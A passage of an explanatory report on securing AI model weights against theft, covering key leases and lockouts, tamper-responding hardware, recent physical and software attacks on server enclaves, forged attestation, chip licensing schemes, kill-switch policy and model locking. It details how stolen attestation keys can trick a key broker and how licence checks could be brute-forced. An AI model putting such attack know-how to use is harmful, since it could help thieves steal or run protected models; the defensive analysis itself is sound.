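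Suspended hosts may still all contact the broker at once when it returns. When Google's servers restarted, they overloaded the database they shared. The service lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each client waits for a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. If 1,000 hosts spread their first retries randomly over ten minutes, the broker receives fewer than two requests a second. This delay does not weaken security, provided that it fits within the lease. The broker also needs enough capacity to release keys to every host well within one lease. At two full key releases a minute, it would need more than eight hours to serve 1,000 wiped hosts, and the first hosts' 5-hour leases would need renewing long before it finished.

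A recovery key is a second way to unlock the weights, which the owner keeps in case the broker permanently loses its keys. Such a loss is possible. Financial Express, citing Control Plane's tracker, reported that some data stored only in AWS's damaged Middle Eastern regions could not be restored. The owner must therefore keep the recovery key somewhere else, such as in a safe in another country, or split it among several officers. The owner must also guard each recovery key, and destroy it if they want to erase the model. RAND's SL5 does not allow recovery keys.

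### Hospitals, vehicles and military equipment

For an office that uses a model to draft letters, a false lockout is a nuisance. In other places, stopping is dangerous in itself.

The Microsoft 365 failure of November 2026 affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. International Business Times reported that hospitals cancelled some operations, some staff went back to paper records, and the failure disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer. The failure mainly affected email and office software. A hospital that relied on a leased model to read scans or prioritise emergency patients could suffer more direct harm. It would need long leases, an alarm at the first missed renewal and a fallback that staff have practised using. The fallback could be a weaker model that needs no lease because its owner can accept the risk of theft.

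A model that steers a vehicle should never shut down on the motorway because its lease has run out. Air traffic control offers a better pattern in the ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off but lets those in the air land. *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) reports that a routine router replacement on November 13, 2026 led to the longest nationwide ground stop in the US in 25 years. A vehicle could follow the same pattern by checking its lease before each journey and finishing the journey even if the lease lapses on the way. The owner then has to cap the length of a journey, because otherwise a thief could avoid the lockout indefinitely by keeping a stolen vehicle switched on.

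Military equipment is the most likely to be captured and has the least reliable contact, since an opponent will jam its radio links. If a drone's model stops after ten minutes without contact, the opponent can disable it with just a jammer. To avoid this, the owner can issue a lease at take-off that covers the planned mission plus a few hours and requires no renewals in flight. If the lease ends early, a simple autopilot that contains no valuable weights can fly the drone home. But if the drone is captured in its first hour, the lease won't expire until after the planned mission, so the owner has to rely on other protections, such as sensors that detect tampering.

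### Locking a model out on purpose

A saboteur can stop the model by blocking renewals for longer than the margin, which may be much easier than breaking into the host. At one site, cutting a cable and jamming the mobile signal may be enough. To stop every site, a saboteur can attack the broker, for example by flooding it with traffic. Such an attack took many Azure-based services offline for several hours in July 2024, according to *Massive AWS Outage Affects Snapchat and Canva* (Curry, 2025). If "several hours" means five or six, a similar attack on a broker would have outlasted a 4-hour margin but not a 24-hour one, while the disruption from the drone strikes on AWS would have outlasted both.

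An attacker trying to force a lockout must block every renewal until the lease expires, because one successful renewal restores the full lease. Long margins, several network routes and permission carried by hand therefore protect against sabotage as well as accidents. Suspending the host limits the harm to an interruption, but if the host wipes the only copy of a key, a few hours of blocking can permanently destroy a customer's work. Where sabotage is more likely than theft, the owner may prefer a host that suspends itself when it loses contact and wipes keys only on a signed order.

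A dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could also cut off every customer by issuing a signed order for emergency disablement. NVIDIA's record of who used it would help only after the customers had been cut off. The owner could require two people to approve the order, but that would also delay it during a real theft. Customers may worry that the owner, or a government with power over the owner, will use the same control as leverage in a dispute.

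After the June 2025 failure, Google planned to make its authorisation checks fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is sensible for a service whose checks include usage quotas. If model hosts also failed open, saboteurs could no longer trigger lockouts by cutting off contact, but a thief could avoid the lockout by disconnecting a host from the network.

A patient thief can prepare a theft by causing false lockouts. If a site loses access to its model every few weeks for no visible reason, its staff will ask for longer leases, an emergency code or an exemption, and the owner may agree to keep the customer. The thief takes the machine once the owner has relaxed the rules. The owner should therefore find out what interrupted a site's renewals before relaxing the rules for it.

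## Hardware that erases keys when tampered with, and attacks that read them first

Under a 24-hour lease, a thief who takes a running machine may have most of a day before it wipes itself. Tamper-responding hardware erases its keys as soon as someone opens or drills into the case, and needs no network connection or clock. Small devices that hold only keys can do this well. The servers that run large models have nothing comparable, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from their enclaves, in two cases with parts costing less than $200.

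### Sensors, a battery and an erasure circuit

A tamper-responding device keeps its keys in a small memory that loses its contents without power. A battery powers this memory when the device is unplugged. If a sensor detects an attack, a circuit disconnects the battery and connects the memory's power line to ground, which drains the remaining charge. This process doesn't use software, so an attacker who controls the processor cannot prevent the erasure.

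| What the sensor monitors | Attack it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Cover or door | Opening the case |
| A mesh of fine conductors around the circuits | Drilling or cutting through the case |
| Temperature | Freezing the memory so that it keeps its contents without power |
| Supply voltage | Disturbing the power so that the processor makes a useful mistake |
| Light | Exposing a chip that normally sits in the dark |

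Voltage attacks still work on devices without good sensors. The Tom's Hardware article *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted a secret key from a flash chip by briefly disturbing its voltage.

A well-documented tamper-responding device is the IBM 4758, a card that banks and others installed in their servers from the late 1990s. Smith and Weingart (1999) describe it in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. IBM wrapped the circuits in several layers of flexible sheet, and the card monitored the conductors in them. These conductors were non-metallic and resembled the material around them, which made them hard to find and bypass. The card's only cable exited between the folds of the sheets, so there was no hole to exploit. IBM then set the whole package in resin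 inside a metal shield. Other sensors monitored temperature, voltage and radiation, since cold and X-rays can make memory retain old values.

The card also kept its own signing key in the battery-backed memory, so an opened card could no longer prove it was genuine. Server processors and GPUs derive their attestation keys from fuses, which keep their values without power, so disconnecting a battery would not erase those keys.

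In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without setting off any sensor, by exploiting a flaw in IBM's banking software for the device. Tamper response protects a key from drilling and probing, but not from an approved program that can export it.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires at Levels 3 and 4

The 4758 was the first device to reach the top level of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the US standard for hardware and software that holds keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, requires a Level 3 module to have a hard coating or a strong enclosure that an attacker is unlikely to get through without wrecking the module. If the module has a removable cover or a door, opening it must trigger zeroization, the destruction of the keys. The module must also either have temperature and voltage sensors or pass tests showing that extreme temperatures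 and voltages do not expose its secrets.

At Level 4, the module needs an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the keys. A Level 3 module may not respond if a thief drills through its side, well away from the door. Level 4 also requires built-in temperature and voltage protection and resistance to deliberately induced faults.

### Why a rack of accelerators is harder to protect

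A hardware security module suits tamper protection because it is small and does little. It produces little heat and nobody needs to open it for repairs, so it can be sealed in resin. Its few cables carry requests and answers, and the keys stay inside.

Accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models, are different in almost every respect. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, so coolant has to flow through it constantly. Thousands of cables connect the chips, and technicians replace parts regularly. The secret is also much larger, since the plaintext weights fill a good part of the GPUs' memory, and every GPU reads them continuously.

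Erasing them after a power cut would take little energy. Each GPU can overwrite its own memory in less than a second, and a rack drawing 120 kilowatts for one second uses about 33 watt-hours, less than many laptop batteries store. But the rack would need a supply that could deliver that energy within a second, and all 72 GPUs would have to be working and running the erasing code, whereas a single circuit does the erasing in a 4758.

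GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, so it is harder for a thief to insert a device between the two than into an ordinary memory slot.

False alarms also become more frequent with many devices. Manufacturers publish the temperatures and voltages their products tolerate, but seldom how often the sensors trigger by mistake. If each device did so once in 1,000 years, an owner with ten security modules would see one false erasure a century, while an owner with 10,000 accelerators would see ten a year. Each erasure would stop a whole copy of the model, because every GPU in a group holds a different part of the weights. A flat battery also erases the key, just as an attack would. As with false lockouts, the owner can recover if another copy of the key exists elsewhere.

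### What the draft SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, wants to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), extends tamper protection to every place where confidential data exists in plaintext, including the accelerators' computing cores and memory as well as the part that stores keys. The draft lets each organisation choose its mechanisms and mentions zeroization as a possible response to tampering.

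It also asks for the following:

- Each accelerator keeps its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot access.
- The accelerator, rather than the host, decides which memory the host may read.
- Accelerators check one another's identity before exchanging data, and encrypt the links between them.
- They run only signed code, down to the small programs that carry out individual calculations.

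Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that current commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. They also find no defence against a host that combines approved operations into a sequence that exports the weights. Designers could have the accelerator check the order of operations, or merge the operations into larger programs that have been verified as a whole.

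Buyers cannot add these features later, and chipmakers need years to develop them. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Memory that outlasts the power

Switching a machine off does not erase its keys immediately. Halderman and colleagues (2008) showed in *Lest We Remember* that ordinary working memory keeps its contents for seconds to minutes after losing power, even when removed from the computer. When they cooled memory chips to about −50°C with a can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. Software could then correct the damaged bits and recover the encryption keys for several widely used disk encryption systems.

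*YAVIN* (2026), a design for processing data inside memory chips, still lists this kind of theft, called a cold-boot attack, among the risks to data that leaves the processor. Enclaves largely prevent it for the processor's memory, because a thief who removes a memory module gets only ciphertext, and the encryption key was inside the processor. A host without an enclave lacks this protection, so it should never rely on a power cut to erase its keys.

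### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

The memory encryption in today's server enclaves is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. An observer who learns what some ciphertexts represent can recognise them when they reappear. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the older encryption varied the ciphertext at every write, and fixing the newer one would require changing the processor hardware.

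Most of the physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven describes Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the cost and duration of WireTap and TEE.fail. For the 2026 attacks, the table draws on *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), *Mior* (XCA, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

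| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes with the machine | Extracts an attestation key |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50; limited access to the motherboard | Gains access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes with the machine | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
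| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP | Software only; control of the host and its firmware | Extracts the secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys |
| Mior, September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only; control of the hypervisor | Reads and changes protected memory, or forges attestation |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts; one brief visit and control of the host's software | On TDX, reads protected memory and forges attestation |

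These attacks now cost much less than experts expected. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment to intercept memory traffic, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their Intel machines had the latest updates and the highest trust status. Intel told them that an update to the processor's internal code could not fix the memory encryption, so affected servers will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

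DDRop drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Server enclaves check neither the age of their data nor whether the latest write arrived, and the old data still decrypts correctly. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers can read a victim's memory and switch the victim into a debugging mode only under TDX's default setting. Under the stronger optional setting, they can still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they run themselves, which would be enough to get a model's key from a broker.

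Someone who breaks into an operator's systems from another country could use the two software-only attacks without entering the building.

### When old data comes back

Wiping a key is a write to memory. If an attacker can block that write, an encrypted copy of the key may remain in the memory module even though the program has recorded a successful wipe. An attacker could also make an old lease reappear in place of a newer order to stop. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test either case, and an attacker would have to intercept the exact write. But both follow from the missing check on the age of data, and that gap weakens the earlier argument that an enclave stops a thief from restoring an old copy of memory.

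The program can check the wipe by reading the location again, if the value comes from the memory module and not from a temporary copy in the processor. Keeping the key in storage inside the chip, as the draft SL5 standard specifies, is a better solution.

After 32 wrong PINs, a typical PC makes the user wait ten minutes for each further attempt, so trying all one million six-digit PINs takes 19 years. The PC keeps the count of wrong attempts in a separate flash chip. Tom's Hardware reports that the Berlin researchers could restore an earlier count, or make the PC act as if the count had gone up when it had not, which cut the time to 20 days. A design that wipes a model's key after a set number of failures would have the same weakness if it kept its count in such a chip.

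### How one stolen attestation key defeats a lease

A thief who extracts an attestation key can imitate an approved machine. Suppose the thief has the encrypted weights and the attestation key from one Intel server. The thief runs an ordinary program, outside any enclave, that requests the data key from the broker. When the broker sends a nonce, the program writes a report containing that nonce, the measurement of the approved software and the thief's temporary public key, and signs the report with the stolen attestation key. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is approved, so the broker sends the data key, encrypted so that only the thief can decrypt it.

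Renewals fail as a defence in the same way. The fake machine can answer the broker every hour with new forged evidence, so the broker never detects the loss of contact that would trigger a cutoff. By then the thief hardly needs the lease anyway, since nothing forces the fake program to stop when the lease ends.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep its data private. The network accepted the fake machine and sent it the secret from which the network derives its other keys. The TEE.fail researchers produced an attestation report with nonsensical measurements that still passed Intel's signature check at the highest trust level.

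Checking the GPU's evidence does not necessarily expose a fake enclave on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, and ran AI programs without any enclave protection. In NVIDIA's design for customers' machines, the enclave on the main processor receives the data key, so a thief's main difficulty is forging that processor's evidence. If the broker instead encrypted the data key so that only a particular GPU could read it, the thief would also need that GPU's secret.

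AMD tries to limit the damage from a stolen key by tying each attestation key to a firmware version. The chip starts with a secret root value and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions. In simplified form, with version numbers from 0 to 255:

value for version v = the root value hashed 255 − v times

Version 10 therefore uses 245 hashes and version 11 uses 244. Someone with the version 11 value can hash it once more to get the value for version 10, but cannot work backwards, so breaking old firmware should not reveal the keys of newer firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root value from an EPYC Milan processor, which lets an attacker calculate the key for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released. Requiring up-to-date firmware is then useless, so a cautious broker would refuse Milan processors altogether.

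Jang observes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre in use. If a broker accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, a thief can choose the weakest processor and buy one second-hand. The owner can instead register each approved chip and allow only one active lease per chip. The thief would then have to extract the key from one of those machines, and using the same identity on a second host would trigger an alarm. This would make theft considerably harder for burglars and hackers, but only slightly harder for an operator who already has a registered machine.

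### When the operator is the suspected thief

Chipmakers say they never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, although it pointed to an optional memory setting that gives some extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

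The server enclaves in the table are not physically tamper-proof, although some guidance for buyers suggests they are. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a statement from Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that enclaves are meant to separate who runs the chip from who controls the data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor. The separation is incomplete because the design is meant to protect data from that company's software but assumes the company won't attack the hardware.

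There are good reasons to place that trust in a large cloud company, including its reputation and the number of employees who would have to keep quiet about an attack. The company also has guards, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected because an attacker must install the interposer in person. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the remaining risks include dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that legally compel access. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can leave no trace, so a later inspection may find nothing.

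A model owner who sends weights to a customer's building is in a much worse position. The customer's staff can open the machine at leisure, and they also control the host's software, which DDRop requires in addition to physical access. The owner bought enclave protection to avoid having to trust the customer, but the customer can defeat it with an attack that costs a few hundred dollars.

Several companies are adding ways to prove where a chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a TDX report from Google's cloud shows that the processor is genuine, but not that it is in a Google building. A machine in a basement can run the same published firmware and produce a report that looks the same. Intel has specified a way for operators to sign a statement about which processors they control, which would expose the basement machine, but the tools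 were not yet available when the post appeared. The statement also would not help if the operator is the suspect, because it only confirms that the operator has the chip.

The owner therefore needs someone other than the operator to control physical access. That could be an independent data centre, or the owner's guards at a locked cage in the customer's building. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone enters the most sensitive areas. It also sets alarm response times of 5 minutes where sensitive material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked away. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and an attacker can install a DDRop interposer in a few minutes, so only the 5-minute response leaves much chance of interrupting the theft. An owner who cannot arrange such control should assume that a determined operator can get the weights, and choose which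 models to send accordingly.

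## Locks built into the chip or into the model

A thief with the weights still needs accelerators to run them and a model that works. Some researchers propose accelerators that won't run without a current licence. Others alter the model so that its answers are useless unless the user has a key or a particular chip. Most of the chip proposals are meant to help governments control who uses AI chips, and protecting stolen weights is at best a side effect.

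### Licences that count clock cycles

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused licence, a short message signed by a regulator or another authority. The chip needs no live connection, because its owner can fetch the licence and load it by hand. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

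Each licence names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip works through these steps:

1. At start-up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version is not older than the minimum it accepts.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has the regulator's signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used.
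3. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number and adds the cycles to its meter.
5. It subtracts cycles as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and goes back to step 2.

These licences have no end date, so an owner can stockpile them. Ten unused weekly licences would keep a chip running for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators grant more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones.

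The chip also needs a record of used licences that nobody can reset. In ordinary flash memory, an attacker could restore an earlier record, much as the Berlin researchers restored an earlier count of wrong PINs. Fuses are safer because a chip can burn them but not repair them. Petrie guesses, however, that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each weekly licence burns one, 100 bits last less than two years. They run out sooner if the chip restarts often, because it loses the rest of its current licence when it powers down. A chip without such memory could send a fresh random number with every licence request, as a host does when it renews a lease.

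The scheme depends on the firmware, so if the manufacturer ever signs a flawed version, any chip that still accepts that version can go on using it indefinitely. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in 2021. It limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, then released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from one of them. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip doesn't have to work out what kind of program it is running. Petrie roughly estimated that a robust version would take six months to develop and a year to deploy, and NVIDIA's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary start-up checks.

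### Thousands of small locks on one chip

Firmware makes a single decision for the whole chip, so an attacker with the right equipment has to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the decision over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. For example, a block might send each packet of data left or right according to its address. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations are wrong.

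Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers up, and generates a 128-bit random nonce. The chip's owner sends the nonces from all the blocks to the authoriser, which signs a licence for each one. After verifying the signature on its licence, a block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it permits, and stops permitting operations when the allowance reaches zero.

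A burglar who unplugs a server with such chips therefore ends up with locked chips, even if no timer has run out. If the burglar instead keeps the server on backup power but idle, the chips could still have most of their allowance after months, because the allowance counts operations rather than hours.

The blocks contain no secrets. They check signatures with a public key that is part of the circuit, so a thief who takes the chip apart learns nothing that helps to forge a licence. Replaying an old licence would work only if its nonce came up again, and Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10^-25.

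The blocks would use few of a chip's transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The estimate leaves out layout, and Petrie concedes that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design. Petrie has published a design but has not built or tested a chip.

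The design is meant to be secure because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits on each chip. A pulse of voltage or laser light might make one circuit skip its check, but the attacker would have to repeat this for all the others, which could run their checks at random times. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and the most common tools for this are too coarse for the smallest features on modern accelerators. Petrie assumes an attacker such as a secret billion-dollar project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Someone who only wants to run one stolen model may need just eight, and could put far more effort into each.

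The authoriser can issue licences that last for days, so that a network failure is less likely to cause a lockout. All but one of the cloud failures listed earlier were shorter than that. Petrie also suggests backup ways to deliver the licences, such as sending them by satellite or carrying them on a drive.

A thief who copied the authoriser's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the owner could not replace the matching public key because it is part of the circuit. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign. Losing every copy of the signing key would be just as bad, because all the chips would stop permanently. The authoriser therefore needs backups in several places, unlike an owner who relies on key erasure.

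An isolated data centre would also have to let the nonces out. Petrie puts them at roughly 10 kilobytes and accepts that this may raise concerns about exfiltration. That is enough space for about 300 data keys of 32 bytes each, and a chip that had been tampered with could send a key out disguised as random numbers.

### Guessing a licence that uses no cryptography

If somebody finds a way to forge the signatures, every block that relies on them fails at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in blocks that use other methods, including some without cryptography. Each block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret random bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 of the bits, and a valid licence has to contain their values.

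Anyone who records the licences gradually learns the secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A thief would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year with the one-second delay per guess built into the block.

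This holds only if the block keeps requiring the same 50 bits until it receives them. If it draws a new nonce after every failure, the thief's task is easier, because some nonces happen to require mostly bits the thief already knows. The thief knows any given bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise has a 1/2 chance of guessing it, so gets each bit right with probability 3/4 and all 50 right with probability (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. Petrie's paper does not include this calculation. At one try a second, a block would accept a forged licence after about 20 days on average.

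The thief still has to break each block separately, since each has its own secret. Breaking 1,000 blocks one after another would take about 56 years. If the chip allowed attempts on all of them at the same time, breaking them all would take about five months on average. The weakness is also easy to fix. If each block stored 20,000 bits and required 100 of them, a forgery would take about three trillion tries, or roughly 100,000 years at one try per second.

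### What a chip lock does for stolen weights

A chip lock does not protect weights that a thief runs on other chips. The lock controls the accelerator but does not change the weight file, so anyone with a readable copy can load it onto an older GPU or one from a manufacturer that does not use locks.

Unlocked chips will be easy to find for a long time. Petrie points out that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace installed chips, and cites an estimate that the stock of NVIDIA computing power doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock starting tomorrow, unlocked chips would still make up half the stock after ten months and about 8% after three years. Even 8% would be far more than a thief needs to run one model.

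The lock helps somewhat when thieves take the whole machine, because they cannot keep running the model on the stolen accelerators once the allowance runs out. But it does not erase the weights, so thieves who can read them from memory can still move them elsewhere.

Petrie mentions that licences could be extended to permit only particular weights or approved programs. A chip could then block a stolen model even if the chip's owner had a valid licence for other work. This would help against theft only if nearly all suitable chips had this feature. The chip would also need a way to detect weights that a thief had slightly altered.

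### The argument over kill switches

Supporters of chip lockouts mostly want to restrict dangerous AI development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a proposed "pause button", controls that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. They acknowledge that not all the hardware mechanisms are ready for use. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see a commercial benefit too. If a chip could reliably report its location and stop working in a prohibited country, governments might let manufacturers keep selling to the countries that smugglers now use as stopovers. They warn that such controls need strong protection against tampering and could expose chip owners' confidential information.

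Manufacturers have objected. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such a control would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology.

The point about hackers applies less directly to Petrie's designs, which have no "off" command for an intruder to send. An intruder could still shut chips down by blocking their licences or destroying the signing keys, and a faulty security block could lock out a legitimate user. The point about trust is harder to answer. Whoever signs the licences can shut down a foreign customer's data centre by not signing new ones, and a customer who can buy chips without this feature has good reason to do so.

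The US Congress has mainly debated tracking chips, a smaller step than disabling them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chips from being smuggled to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's engineers seem to have been less doubtful. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

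The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill that same March. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism has to detect whether a chip has been diverted, so a chip that merely reported its location would meet the requirement. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and even periodic inspections would count. Rehman criticises the inspection option because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department would also have to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, so lockouts might be considered again.

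The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes requires location tracking or inventory monitoring. NVIDIA announced the same week that specialist cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

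A separate proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a model that cost at least $100 million to train. The bill, which James (2026) reported on in July in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. The order would work on a company that can be fined, but a thief running a stolen copy would have no reason to obey it.

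### A model whose most important weights are missing

A lock built into the model stays in every copy, whatever chip the thief uses. Researchers call this model locking. Anyone can load and run the file, which is not encrypted in the ordinary sense, but without the key the model's answers are little better than guesses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, present a method called ADALOC. It relies on the fact that a small share of a network's weights has most of the influence on its answers. The owner locks a model as follows:

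1. For each artificial neuron, add up the sizes of its weights, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with the weights 0.5 and −2 scores 2.5.
2. In each layer, select the 5% of neurons with the highest scores.
3. Record the positions and values of their weights. These values are the key.
4. Set those weights to zero in the copy that goes out.

To unlock the model, an authorised program writes the recorded values back into their positions. The positions don't have to be secret, since anyone can see where the zeros are.

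At 5% of the weights, this key would be about 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model, compared with 32 bytes for a cryptographic data key. It is too large to copy by hand, but also awkward to store safely. Wang and colleagues want to keep it in an enclave, but note that the secure memory available to programs on small devices is typically about 10 megabytes.

They tested the method on networks that sort images or text into categories. The table shows how often each model chose the right category. The last column gives the best result from an attack in which a thief retrained the locked model on up to 20% of the original kind of data.

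| Model and task | With the key | Without the key | Random guessing | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 10% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 10% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 88.9% | 1.0% | 1% | 6.1% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% | Not tested |
| BERT, AG News (news topics) | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% | Not tested |

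Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the collapse. Zeroing the largest 5% of a layer's weights removes at least 5% of their variance, which measures how widely they spread around zero. In a simplified network with L layers, this shrinks the main part of the variation in the output to at most 0.95^L of its old value. With 150 layers that is less than 0.05%, so the network gives nearly the same answer to every input. With ten layers the limit is 60%, which would not make a model useless, so the measured results are better evidence than the theorem.

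The main advance over earlier locks is that the owner can update the model. For a new task, the owner retrains only the weights in the key and leaves the other 95% unchanged, so authorised users need only a new key. This sometimes lowers accuracy. On TweetEval, a test of judging the sentiment of tweets, the language model DeBERTa reached 66.2% when only the key was retrained and 74.5% when all the weights were.

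### A model that runs properly on one kind of chip

ADALOC must restore the missing weights before the model can run, so a thief who reads the memory at that moment gets a complete model. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the weights in the wrong order and having the accelerator correct for the order during the calculation.

Suppose two neurons produce the values 3 and 5, and the next step multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. The correct result is 3 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 1. The owner stores the two weights in reverse order, so an ordinary chip computes −3 + 10 = 7. A chip with the key swaps the two values first and gets −5 + 6 = 1. The readable weights in memory stay in the wrong order.

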